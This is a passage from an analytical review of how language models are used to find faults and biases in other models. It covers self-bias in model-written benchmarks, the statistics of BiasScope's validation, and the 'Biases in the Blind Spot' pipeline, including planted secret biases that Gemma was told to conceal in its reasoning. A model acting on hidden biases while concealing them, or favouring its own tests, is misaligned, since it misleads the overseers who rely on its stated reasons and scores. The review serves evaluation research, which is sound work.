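Xu and colleagues had no correct ranking of the translators for these passages, so they compared the rank each model gave itself with the ranks its rivals gave it. This can make a fair model look biased. Suppose three models are equally good, but two of them always rank themselves first. The third is fair and gives itself an average rank of 2. Each rival takes first place on its own test, so the fair model's average rank on those tests is 2.5. The formula then gives the fair model a self-bias of −0.5. This can happen only if at least one model is biased,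 so the finding that self-bias exists still holds, but the figures for individual models may be too large.

Peer grades can still be a good guide to quality. Margalit and colleagues also had their models grade answers to 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers. The models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with the average grades from their peers, compared with 0.538 for the grades they gave themselves. However, each model had eleven peers, so favouritism by one peer affected the average much less than it does among three.

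Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used benchmarks written by people as the reference instead. Tests differ in difficulty, so they first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between two of these relative scores:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

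Positive values now indicate an advantage. For example, a model that matches the average on the human test has a relative score of 1. With a self-bias of 0.103, it would score 1.103 on the test it wrote, or about 66% if the reference models average 60%.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions and answer keys. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Models may have seen the questions in human benchmarks during training, and Yuan and colleagues found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such exposure raises a model's score on the human test, which hides some of its self-bias, and lowers the other models' relative scores, which exaggerates theirs.

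### Wrong answer keys

Yuan and colleagues then looked for three sources of self-bias by changing one part of a benchmark at a time. Each percentage in the table is one effect's share of the sum of all three.

| Source | What the researchers changed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The model wrote the answer key for human questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
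| Question domain | The model chose the questions, but o3-mini reworded and labelled them | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | The model paraphrased human questions and kept the human answer key | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The three effects in mathematics add up to 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so they must overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators to measure question domain, because human annotation would have been impractical at that scale. The model's own tendencies and mistakes could therefore have affected the question-domain row, but not the much larger effect of wrong labels, which the researchers measured with human questions and answer keys.

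Wrong labels tend to raise the score of the model that wrote them, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y), the chance that its answer matches a label it wrote separately is the sum of p(y)² over all possible answers. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 20%. Its true accuracy is 20%, but it will score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on its own answer key.

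Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Averaged over a group of models, expected accuracy with self-written labels is never lower than with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. The gap depends on the squared differences between the models' answer probabilities, so it disappears if they all make the same mistakes equally often.

### Combining several authors

SILENCER's remedy is to have several models write a benchmark together. Each model first lists ways questions could vary, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Each model then merges all the lists into an improved one, which guides the questions it writes. This is meant to stop models from keeping to subjects they handle well.

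A randomly chosen model paraphrases each question so that no test keeps a single model's style. All the models then answer the question, and the model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning before deciding on the final label.

In the last step, a program combines the tests. It starts with equal weights and scores each model on the weighted mixture. It then calculates how closely the scores on each test correlate with the scores on the mixture, and gives more weight to tests with higher correlations. The program repeats this process with the new weights until they settle. Finally, it draws questions from each test in proportion to the test's weight.

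Across three subjects and two methods of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The mathematics results show how much the stages contributed with one of the two methods.

| Version of the benchmark | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One author | 0.121 | 0.786 |
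| With shared attributes, paraphrasing and label checks | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| With an equal mixture of tests | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With a weighted mixture of tests | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Mixing tests from three models accounted for most of the improvement. Much of the drop in self-bias is dilution, because each model wrote only a third of the questions it answers. The label checks had less effect than the importance of wrong labels would suggest. The three steps before mixing raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

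The weighting would suit fault-finding less well than ranking. It favours tests that agree with the group, which makes sense when the aim is an accurate ranking, but a teacher that disagrees with the others may have found a fault they missed, and its tests would get less weight.

### From inflated scores to missed faults

The results apply most directly when a model searches for its own faults. Perez and colleagues came close to this by using Gopher models as teacher, target and classifier. Inflated scores hide faults in this setup. The model in the earlier example fails 80% of the time, but grading it with its own answer key would give a failure rate of 32%. A model that avoids what it does badly will also write fewer tests that could expose those weaknesses, and careful grading cannot make up for the missing tests.

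When the teacher is a different model, a wrong label can instead count the target's correct answer as a failure, which creates an artefact. BiasScope's objectively correct labels largely protect it against this, so the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' analysis can have little effect on its results. Their estimate that style has a small effect is less reassuring because it comes from paraphrased questions. BiasScope's teacher writes to persuade, so its style could matter far more.

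Evidence from software supports the idea that reliable labels remove much of the problem. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write difficult questions about whether a software version meets a stated requirement. They discarded the models' answers and calculated the correct ones with existing programs. None of the six models they tested did significantly better on questions from its own company. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse, scoring 70.0% on Gemini's questions and 83.9% on those from the other two companies. The other five did 3 to 10 points better on their own company's questions, and with only 60 such questions each, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of that size.

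The request for difficult questions may also have mattered. Xu and colleagues asked for passages "suitable for translation", which doesn't direct a model toward its own weaknesses. Red-teamers ask for failures, as Chen and Liu did in effect, and this may counteract a model's tendency to avoid its weaknesses.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results. It tested models from eight families on computer-science questions that those families had written. Six families did better on their own questions, though by at most 2.6 percentage points, while Qwen3 did 3.1 points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse. These are raw differences in accuracy, so a family that writes harder questions will seem to be at a disadvantage on its own test. The results can't rule out self-bias as Yuan and colleagues define it.

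The closest experiment to fault-finding is *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on flaws that GPT-5.5 had inserted on purpose. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant, with a single flaw in one conversation of each pair, such as a made-up answer or an unnecessary refusal. A judge had to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and name the type of flaw. The instructions to GPT-5.5 fixed the correct answers in advance, so no model's later opinion decided the score.

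The researchers then repeated the process with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer. Among 21 judges, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979 between the two sets. The second set had only 107 pairs, compared with 652 in the first, and nobody had checked it by hand. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain why the two writers moved several places in the expected directions while the order of the others hardly changed.

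This supports both sides of the dispute. Writing the test substantially changed the author model's own rank, even though the answer key did not depend on its judgement. But it barely affected comparisons among models that had written nothing, including relatives of the two writers such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xu and colleagues similarly found that Gemini, GPT and Claude ranked three weaker open models in the same order when each tested them in Bemba. Self-bias is therefore less of a concern when a developer uses one model to compare several others than when the comparison includes the model that wrote the test.

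A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable list of flaws, however. Tang and colleagues chose seven types of flaw before either writer began, so neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 could leave one out. The types came partly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested additions to the researchers' initial list and also ranked first among the judges in both sets. Helping to define the types probably didn't give it much of an advantage, because the order of the judges changed little when the researchers stopped requiring them to name the type. But the experiment can't show which flaws the judges would have faced if GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 had drawn up the list.

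## Whether validation removes faults the teacher created

If teachers influence the tests they write, the reliability of the results depends heavily on validation. A candidate that names no real fault can still pass if the target's verdicts shift by chance, or if the teacher's rewriting changes something other than the named property. Adding test cases reduces the role of chance but doesn't reduce unintended effects of the rewriting. A larger sample makes those effects easier to detect, so the candidate becomes more likely to pass.

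BiasScope's validation rule gives almost no protection against chance findings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) controls strictly for chance and also screens the teacher's writing, but some artefacts can survive its method too.

### A rule that accepts any rise

Lai and colleagues accept a candidate bias if the target makes even slightly more errors on the rewritten pairs than on the originals. They report the error rates for all fourteen biases that BiasScope accepted for Qwen3-8B, six of which appear below.

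| Accepted bias | Errors on original pairs | Errors after rewriting | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration bias | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.1 |
| Information bias | 36.7% | 42.3% | 5.6 |
| Formatting bias | 36.6% | 40.5% | 3.9 |
| Action bias | 36.7% | 40.5% | 3.8 |
| Stereotype bias | 36.7% | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Moral licensing | 36.7% | 37.1% | 0.4 |

The rise for moral licensing amounts to two or three extra wrong verdicts in 620. The error rate on the original pairs varied just as much, although the pairs never changed. It was 36.7% in the first round, 36.6% in the second, and 37.1% in the third and fourth. Lai and colleagues had fixed the random seeds and set the target to always choose its most probable next word, which should have made its verdicts repeatable. Going by the rounded figures, BiasScope would have rejected moral licensing if the teacher had proposed it in the third round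 instead of the first.

Moral licensing was an odd choice for this test. The teacher's definition for Qwen3-8B concerns an explanation of how to create fake news, accompanied by ethical warnings. It is hard to see how a teacher could rewrite a wrong answer to one of JudgeBench's maths problems to show this bias. Errors in mathematics and coding fell slightly after the rewriting, and the overall rise in errors came from the reasoning questions.

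A short calculation shows how often a harmless candidate would pass. Suppose a rewrite changes 10% of the 620 verdicts, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. The error rate then stays the same on average, but it varies from test to test:

standard deviation of the change = √(620 × 0.10) / 620 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If a teacher proposed twenty harmless candidates, the error rate would rise in about 47% of the tests, so BiasScope would accept nine or ten of them.

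The 10% is an assumption, but Ye and colleagues provide a rough guide. They had six graders judge the same unchanged pairs twice. The graders' verdicts changed on 0.1% to 3% of pairs with factual questions, where one answer was usually clearly better, and on 7.5% to 14.4% of pairs from preference datasets, where the answers were closer in quality. The graders were 2024 models that generated text with some randomness, unlike BiasScope's targets. But a rewrite changes the text, which can change a close decision even when the grader always gives the same verdict on identical text.

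The rule is even more lenient if rewriting makes the target's verdicts flip at random. Qwen3-8B judges about 63% of the original pairs correctly, so random flips would add more errors than they remove. If each verdict had a 10% chance of flipping, the error rate would rise by 2.7 percentage points on average, and nearly every harmless candidate would pass.

However, chance and confusion don't explain most of the list. Twelve of the fourteen biases raised errors by at least 3.8 points, about three times the standard deviation in the example. Elaboration bias raised them by 10.1 points, which confusion alone could produce only if the rewriting flipped 38% of the verdicts at random. Something in those rewrites made Qwen3-8B more likely to choose wrong answers.

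### Corrected answers and longer answers

Lai and colleagues checked two ways the rewriting might have misled them. One was that the teacher might have accidentally corrected some of the wrong answers, in which case the target would be right to accept them. To test this, Lai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare the final answers in each pair. It judged that the supposedly wrong answer matched the right one in 6.6% of 610 original pairs and 8.5% of 1,838 rewritten pairs covering three biases. The 6.6% presumably reflects mistakes by GPT-OSS-120B or in the dataset's labels, since every original pair should contain one wrong answer.

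The difference of about two points could be chance, and it is much smaller than the average 6.9-point rise in errors. Accidental corrections therefore can't explain most of BiasScope's results, though they could explain rises as small as those for moral licensing and stereotype bias.

The teacher could also have made the wrong answers longer. In a test on RewardBench, its rewrites for a mixture of biases were nearly a third longer than the originals, despite its length limit. Lai and colleagues shortened the rewritten answers to about their original length and had two targets grade them again. They did the same with answers the teacher rewrote only to display length bias.

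| Target | Rewritten for | Errors on originals | Errors after rewriting | Errors after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Mixture of biases | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Llama | Length bias only | 24.9% | 58.5% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | Mixture of biases | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |
| Mistral | Length bias only | 34.7% | 65.7% | 29.9% |

For the mixture of biases, errors rose by an average of 20.8 points before cutting and 2.2 points after. Lai and colleagues conclude that length alone does not explain the rise. The answers padded for length support this conclusion, because after cutting they misled the targets less often than the originals did. But cutting also removed almost nine-tenths of the rise from the mixture of biases, so length may have caused much of it.

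Cutting answers is too crude to show how much length matters. It can remove an answer's conclusion, which would make the answer less convincing for reasons unrelated to length, so the 2.2 points may be too low. It also removed, on average, more than half of each padded answer but less than a third of the others, so it didn't affect the two sets equally. Lai and colleagues used RewardBench because cutting could spoil the answers in JudgeBench, so they have no length check on the data used to decide whether a bias passes. Having the teacher redo any rewrite that came out too long would avoid these problems.

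### What a placebo rewrite would add

BiasScope's teacher has to write persuasively whatever the bias, so a rewrite for a meaningless bias could still make a wrong answer more convincing. When Lai and colleagues compare rewritten answers with untouched originals, the difference has three parts:

rise in errors = effect of rewriting by this teacher + effect of the named bias + chance

A *placebo rewrite* measures the effect of rewriting alone. The teacher gets the same prompt and length limit, but no bias to add. Researchers then compare each candidate with the placebo instead of the original. Several sets of placebo rewrites would also show how much the error rate varies by chance.

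The placebo result could change BiasScope's list a great deal or hardly at all. If placebo rewriting raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 37%, the error rates for nearly every bias on the list would still be well above the placebo rate. If it raised the rate to 42%, six of the fourteen biases would fall below it, including action bias and formatting bias, and information bias would exceed it by only 0.3 points. Elaboration bias's margin would shrink from 10.1 points to 4.8. Lai and colleagues report no placebo, so their results are compatible with either case.

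The closest published method is the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues use for reward models. In BiasScope, this would mean having the teacher add a bias to an answer, then remove it, and comparing the two rewrites.

The target may still have a fault when a candidate bias raises its errors no more than the placebo does. If placebo rewriting alone raised errors by five points, the target would be more likely to accept wrong answers written in the teacher's polished style. A developer would want the report to list that weakness once, not as several biases with different names.

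### Paired tests in "Biases in the Blind Spot"

Arcuschin and colleagues study models that decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They look for attributes that change a model's decision without being cited as a factor in its written reasoning. Several OpenAI models together act as the teacher. o3 proposes candidate attributes, and GPT-4.1-mini then writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the attribute being tested and one that weakens or removes it. To test for gender bias, for example, it may change "Neil" to "Neila".

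This design provides some of the benefit of a placebo, because the same teacher writes both versions and any general polish it adds should affect them about equally. The match is imperfect because one version is sometimes the original, unchanged. In one pair, GPT-4.1-mini changed the name Allison Kelly to Allen Kelly for the male version and kept the original name for the female one.

The researchers compare the decisions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two versions got different decisions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 loan applications.

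| | Weakened version approved | Weakened version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened version approved | 600 | 70 |
| Strengthened version rejected | 40 | 290 |

In 890 pairs, the attribute made no difference. If it had no effect at all, the other 110 pairs should split about evenly, but they split 70 to 40. The test statistic is

(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) ≈ 8.2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. In other words, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in a thousand. The effect size is the difference between the approval rates, 67% and 64%, or three percentage points.

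A p-value of 0.004 is convincing when one candidate is tested but not when a hundred are, because some harmless candidates will get low values by luck. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of candidates. For a hundred candidates the threshold is 0.0005, so the candidate in the example would fail. With the same proportions in 2,500 applications, the split would be 175 to 100, the p-value would be about 0.000006, and the candidate would pass.

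BiasScope's data are also paired, since every rewritten answer has an original, so Lai and colleagues could apply McNemar's test without running any model again. If a rewrite changed 62 verdicts, as in the earlier example, a single candidate would need a rise of about 2.5 points to pass at 0.05, or about 4.2 points with a correction for fifty candidates. Nine of Qwen3-8B's fourteen biases would clear the 4.2-point threshold, "numerical bias" would be borderline, and four would fail. The threshold would be higher if the rewrites changed more verdicts.

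To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues test each candidate in stages, starting with 200 pairs and doubling the sample each time. Repeated testing gives luck more opportunities, so they demand much stronger evidence early on. When a fraction t of the data is in, the threshold is

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off for the final threshold. For a final threshold of 0.0005, z is 3.48. Halfway through the data it becomes 4.92, and a candidate needs a p-value below about one in a million to pass early. The pipeline also drops a candidate if its estimated chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early in these ways saves about a third of the total cost.

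The strict design also makes the pipeline miss small effects. If 20% of pairs get different decisions, a test on 1,600 pairs with a significance threshold of 0.001 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. The pipeline's 52 reported biases had an average effect of only 3.4 points, so it probably missed many others of that size. Arcuschin and colleagues say that their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds because the strict design suppresses borderline findings. That is a reason to treat the number of biases as a lower bound, but not their sizes, because a small effect is most likely to pass a strict test when chance has exaggerated it.

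One of their figures makes the findings look weaker than they are. A third of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems inconsistent with such low p-values. The method used for the intervals treats the two sets of applications as if they described different people. In the invented example, that method would give three points plus or minus about four, while using the pairing would give three plus or minus about two.

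### Screening the teacher's writing

No statistical test can detect when a pair differs in more than the named attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore have GPT-5.2 rate up to 100 pairs for each candidate on a five-point scale, from an invalid comparison to one that cleanly isolates the attribute. A candidate goes forward only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. This check removed 235 of 556 candidates, or 42%. It removed 65% in hiring, where changing a resume often means adding or deleting qualifications, compared with 20% in lending and 27% in admissions.

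Resume length was one of the candidates removed. GPT-4.1-mini was supposed to produce a longer and a shorter version of each resume. The shorter versions lost about 35% of their text, including specific achievements and sometimes whole jobs, so a preference for the longer ones could have been reasonable. For school prestige, the teacher sometimes compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. BiasScope has no comparable step, so a target could fail its test because of an unrequested change, and BiasScope would attribute the failure to the named bias.

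Screening can also make the pipeline miss faults. A model may well have an unreasonable preference for long resumes or young applicants, but the pipeline will not report it if the teacher can't write a clean test for it. In the earlier chain of probabilities, these candidate biases fail at the step of writing valid tests.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 screens accurately is fairly limited. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs and came within one point of GPT-5.2's rating in 80% of cases, but a one-point difference can decide whether a pair passes, since 3 counts as a failure and 4 as a pass. GPT-5.2 also comes from the same company as the models that proposed the attributes and wrote the pairs, so it may miss the same unintended changes that they do.

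### Forty hidden biases

Arcuschin and colleagues also planted faults in Gemma 3 27B to see whether the pipeline would find them. For each of 20 attributes, they instructed the model to approve loan applicants who had the attribute and reject those who didn't, or the reverse. They also told it either to hide this preference (the secret cases) or to mention it openly (the overt cases), which gave 80 cases in total.

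The pipeline reported 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and got the direction right every time. It correctly filtered out all 40 overt biases, because it drops any attribute that the target cites as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions. The same filter caused all six misses. Those six biases had significant effects, but GPT-5-mini, which checks the target's reasoning, wrongly marked them as cited.

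The 85% covers only the testing and acceptance of candidates, so it does not estimate the chance that a real fault reaches the report. The researchers took the 20 attributes they planted from the list that the pipeline had produced in its main run on loans, so the teacher had already thought of all of them. They write that they ran the full pipeline for each case, but not whether o3 proposed a fresh list or the pipeline reused the old one. Either way, no planted bias was missed because the teacher had failed to propose it.

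The planted biases were also unusually easy to detect. Gemma was instructed to always approve one group and always reject the other, whereas the natural biases the pipeline reported shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 points.

The bigger gap for artefacts is that none of the 80 cases tested a target on an attribute that made no difference to it. The overt cases show that the pipeline detects stated reasons, but not how often it reports a bias the target doesn't have. To measure that, researchers would need targets known to be unaffected by an attribute, so that any reported effect must come from chance or the teacher's writing.

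### Running the same teacher again

In another check, Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions with five random seeds. It reported a gender bias in all five runs, biases for proficient English and formal tone in four, and a bias towards ethnic minorities in two. No two runs reported opposite biases. A developer who ran the pipeline only once would have had about a 60% chance of missing the ethnicity bias, though five runs give only a rough estimate.

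The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini write three new sets of pairs for nine hiring attributes, and gave them to Gemma 3 12B with its randomness turned off. No effect changed direction, which is reassuring, but the sizes were less consistent. The standard deviation across the three sets averaged 0.64 points, and one version of the gender bias measured 2.0 points in two sets and 0.2 in the third, even though the teacher, instructions and resumes were the same.

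The researchers don't discuss one pattern in the detailed results. Four of the nine attributes were biases that the pipeline had reported in earlier runs, and their effects averaged 1.6 points. The other five had not reached significance earlier, yet their effects averaged 2.0 points. All 27 measurements were positive, so Gemma always preferred the strengthened version.

Some of these preferences are sensible, since an employer may well want someone who is willing to relocate or can operate equipment. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4.1-mini tended to write a slightly better resume when adding something than when removing something. Repeating the experiment with the same teacher can't rule this out, because the same tendency would affect every run. Placebo pairs could help too. The teacher would add or remove a detail that should not affect the decision, and the researchers would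 check whether Gemma still preferred the version with the addition.

### Real effects under doubtful names

A significant result shows that two sets of texts led to different decisions, but not that the teacher correctly named the difference between them. For example, the pipeline reported that Gemma 3 27B favours formal language in loan applications, with an effect of 4.4 points and a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁹. In the pair that Arcuschin and colleagues use as an illustration, the casual applicant wants money for "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants a holiday that will allow "my family and me to recharge". Gemma rejected the first application and approved the second, but the second also mentions a family, so the two differ in more than tone. One pair can't show how common unintended differences like this were, but this attribute had passed GPT-5.2's screening.

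QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also favoured job applicants who speak Spanish, by 4.0 points. The label suggests a preference for language skills, but the model could be responding to an ethnic association. Some of the edits also added relevant work experience, such as translating technical documents or working in bilingual education. The researchers tested the ethnic explanation using four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination.

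| Model | Spanish | French | German | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

If these models valued any second language, French and German should have helped about as much as Spanish. The researchers infer that the effect partly reflects ethnicity or culture, but warn that none of these results remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They also left out QwQ-32B, the only model for which the pipeline had reported the bias. Still, the experiment shows how to check a label by changing the property it names in several ways and seeing whether the effect appears across those changes or only with one particular edit.

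The gender and race findings hold up better under this kind of check than the others. The teacher signalled gender through first names, pronouns and explicit words such as "male". Every gender bias the pipeline reported favoured women, across three tasks and several companies' models, and every race or ethnicity bias favoured the minority group. An accidental change in one type of edit is unlikely to produce such agreement. Karvonen and Marks had also found both biases on the same resumes using attributes they chose by hand, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the teacher's labels.

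## Biases the teacher never proposes

Validation can only accept or reject the candidates it receives. If a grading model favours answers that quote poetry and the teacher never suggests this, no test will look for it, however large the sample. *Candidate coverage* is the share of a target's real faults that the teacher proposes, and it sets a ceiling on the whole search:

share of real faults reported ≤ candidate coverage

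A bias the teacher never proposes is missing from the report, so developers can't look it up and retest it as they can a candidate that failed validation. A target with many such biases can get the same report as a target with none. Measuring coverage requires a separate list of the target's real biases, which developers rarely have. They can try to estimate how many biases were missed from the overlap between several teachers' findings.

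### Thirty applications and a prompt

In the pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues built for hiring, loan and admissions decisions, a program first sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 receives these thirty applications, without the target's decisions or reasoning, and lists attributes that might influence a decision. The later tests use between 766 and 2,500 applications per attribute, so the applications used to propose an attribute make up very little of the evidence for it. But the list depends on the applications and o3's expectations, and a preference peculiar to one target cannot influence the list.

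Thirty applications are also a small sample. An attribute found in 1% of applications has about a 26% chance of appearing among thirty chosen at random (1 − 0.99³⁰). If it doesn't appear, o3 may still propose it, but nothing in the sample would suggest it.

The prompt further narrows the search by directing o3 to what "a malicious or biased human" might pick up from an application, especially factors that should not matter, such as "protected attributes or incidental metadata". Each candidate bias must have a direction, either between two opposites (male or female) or along a scale (higher or lower). This makes the biases easy to test but unlikely to capture a target that rates middle-aged applicants above both younger and older ones, or one that penalises women only in certain occupations. The hiring task couldn't have revealed the second pattern because every application was for a software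 engineering job.

o3 produced 260 candidates for hiring, 256 for loans and 131 for admissions, but many were near-duplicates. A deduplication step removed 65 of the loan candidates and only three of the hiring candidates. The hiring results list thirteen biases that reached significance in at least one model. Six concern gender, six concern race and one concerns Spanish. The gender entries include "Favors Male – Gender", "Favors male – gender" and "Favors Male – gender identity", which differ mainly in how the teacher edits the resume. Arcuschin and colleagues keep them separate because different edits may capture different aspects of a bias. That helps to confirm a gender bias, but six tests of gender add no more coverage than one.

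Across all three tasks, 23 of the 26 listed biases concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion. The targets may be most sensitive to these attributes, and the pipeline discards many other attributes because the targets openly cite them. But o3 was prompted for protected attributes, so finding gender and race again is little evidence of how well it would do with a bias that wasn't suggested in the prompt.

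The results tables make the gaps harder to see because they use "n.s." both for attributes that had no significant effect on a model and for attributes that o3 never proposed in that model's run. In the hiring table, 45 of 91 cells are marked "n.s.". Every model's hiring run had 90 candidates, which suggests that all seven models shared one list and that these cells record real tests. But the caption doesn't rule out that o3 never proposed some of these attributes for some models, so a reader can't treat an "n.s." as evidence that a model lacks the bias.

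Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that "biases that the LLM does not think to propose will not be tested", a limit they consider unavoidable in any automated method of generating hypotheses.

### Where BiasScope starts and where it stops

BiasScope's teacher has more information, because it reads the target's mistakes and explanations before proposing biases. Lai and colleagues tested whether the starting library affects what it finds. They replaced the usual seven biases with five social ones, covering gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes, pronouns, culture and names, and ran one round on three targets. The pipeline reported 12 biases for Qwen2.5-7B, 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and 21 for Mistral-7B. Nearly all were of the kind it had found before, such as "complexity bias" and "confirmation bias", and a few were moral biases. Lai and colleagues take this as some evidence that social biases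 hardly affect these models when they grade.

The teacher's instructions are another possible explanation. They ask for a "cognitive bias" and, when the teacher merges its findings, describe it as "an expert in cognitive bias classification", so it is likely to use textbook names regardless of what the target did. The prompt for naming biases also gives length bias as an example of a valid answer, though it tells the teacher to ignore the example's content. Length bias wasn't in the social library, yet it appears in all three lists, with a definition that matches the prompt's example word for word. These graders may well favour long answers, but the definition evidently came from the prompt.

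The design also makes social biases unlikely to appear as discoveries. The merging step would probably have combined a newly noticed gender bias with "gender stereotype bias", which was already in the library. Any candidate social bias that survived merging would then have to increase errors on JudgeBench, where the questions are factual and technical, so names and pronouns are unlikely to matter. The absence of social biases from the lists is therefore weak evidence that the targets lack them. A better test would rewrite answers about people to display each of the five starting biases and check whether the graders made more mistakes.

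The reason the search stops is similarly unclear. For Qwen3-8B, BiasScope accepted nine biases in the first round, four in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. Lai and colleagues see the same levelling-off across their targets and conclude that the search gradually exhausts the biases it can discover. But the teacher may have stopped proposing new biases while the target still had others. Merging would also slow the count, because each bias added to the library gives the teacher one more entry to match new candidates against.

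Lai and colleagues' single-round runs on different amounts of data help here. The table gives the number of accepted biases for all three targets.

| Target | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 22 |

The last quarter of the data revealed seven more biases in Mistral-7B, just after the count had seemed to level off. The same teacher proposed more biases when given new mistakes, so neither the target's biases nor the teacher's proposals can have been exhausted at 75% of the data. A search that levels off after four rounds on the same questions may therefore have found only the biases those questions can reveal. However, some of the additional biases may be harmless candidates that passed by chance, so the real gain may be smaller.

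### A direct measure of coverage

Researchers have measured coverage for image classifiers, where datasets with detailed labels provide a list of known biases. In *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a written description of a classification task and asked what might affect a classifier's accuracy. For a smile classifier, for example, it suggested lighting, glasses, skin tone and camera angle. Their program then found images to match each suggestion and compared the classifier's accuracy on them. Like o3 in the hiring task, the teacher never saw the target's answers.

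CelebA, one of the two datasets, contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. When a classifier detects one attribute, the other 39 are possible sources of bias. The researchers counted an attribute as a known bias if the classifier's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between images with and without it. ImageNet-X, the other dataset, labels everyday images with 16 factors, such as orientation. The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* separates biases the teacher never proposed from those lost later in the search. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers, using images from Bing.

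| Outcome for each known bias | CelebA (FaceXFormer) | ImageNet-X (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| Found, with the right direction | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Found, with the wrong direction | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Proposed but not detected | 9.9% | 16.8% |
| Never proposed | 70.9% | 66.9% |

Coverage was about 29% on CelebA and 33% on ImageNet-X. On CelebA, nearly nine-tenths of the biases the search missed were ones the teacher never proposed, so perfect images and tests would have recovered only a small part of the missed biases.

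These figures may understate what the teacher proposed. Its wording rarely matched the labels exactly, so a program compared the two by meaning and counted only close matches. With a looser threshold, the total share of missed biases on CelebA fell from 81% to 60%, although the researchers considered many of the additional matches false. The teacher was also a small model from 2024, and some labels, such as "pointy nose" and "oval face", are details that few people would think to list. The percentages don't carry over to language models, but they show that far more biases can be lost at the proposal stage than in testing.

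The human labels were incomplete too. About 68% of the biases the search reported on CelebA, and 82% on ImageNet-X, matched nothing in the annotations. Some were mistakes, as when the teacher proposed "age" as a bias in a classifier that detects youth. Others look like real weaknesses that the annotators hadn't labelled, such as ResNet50's better performance on minibuses photographed in daylight.

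### Candidates from people

The simplest remedy is to let people add to the teacher's list. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline has this option, which they used to check whether three biases found in one task also appeared in the other two. One was a preference for fluent English, which the pipeline had reported for loans. In hiring, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points on the model they tested, compared with 1.5 to 6 points for the biases in the main results. The model cited language ability in 79% of the relevant responses, so the pipeline would not have reported it as a hidden bias. Still, the experiment shows that a person can easily carry an idea from one task to another, while the teacher starts afresh each time.

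Testing more candidates reduces statistical power only slightly. Going from 90 to 180 would halve the pipeline's significance threshold, but by a standard approximation, an effect would need to be only about 4% larger to have the same chance of detection. Writing and running the additional tests would be a bigger drawback than the lost power.

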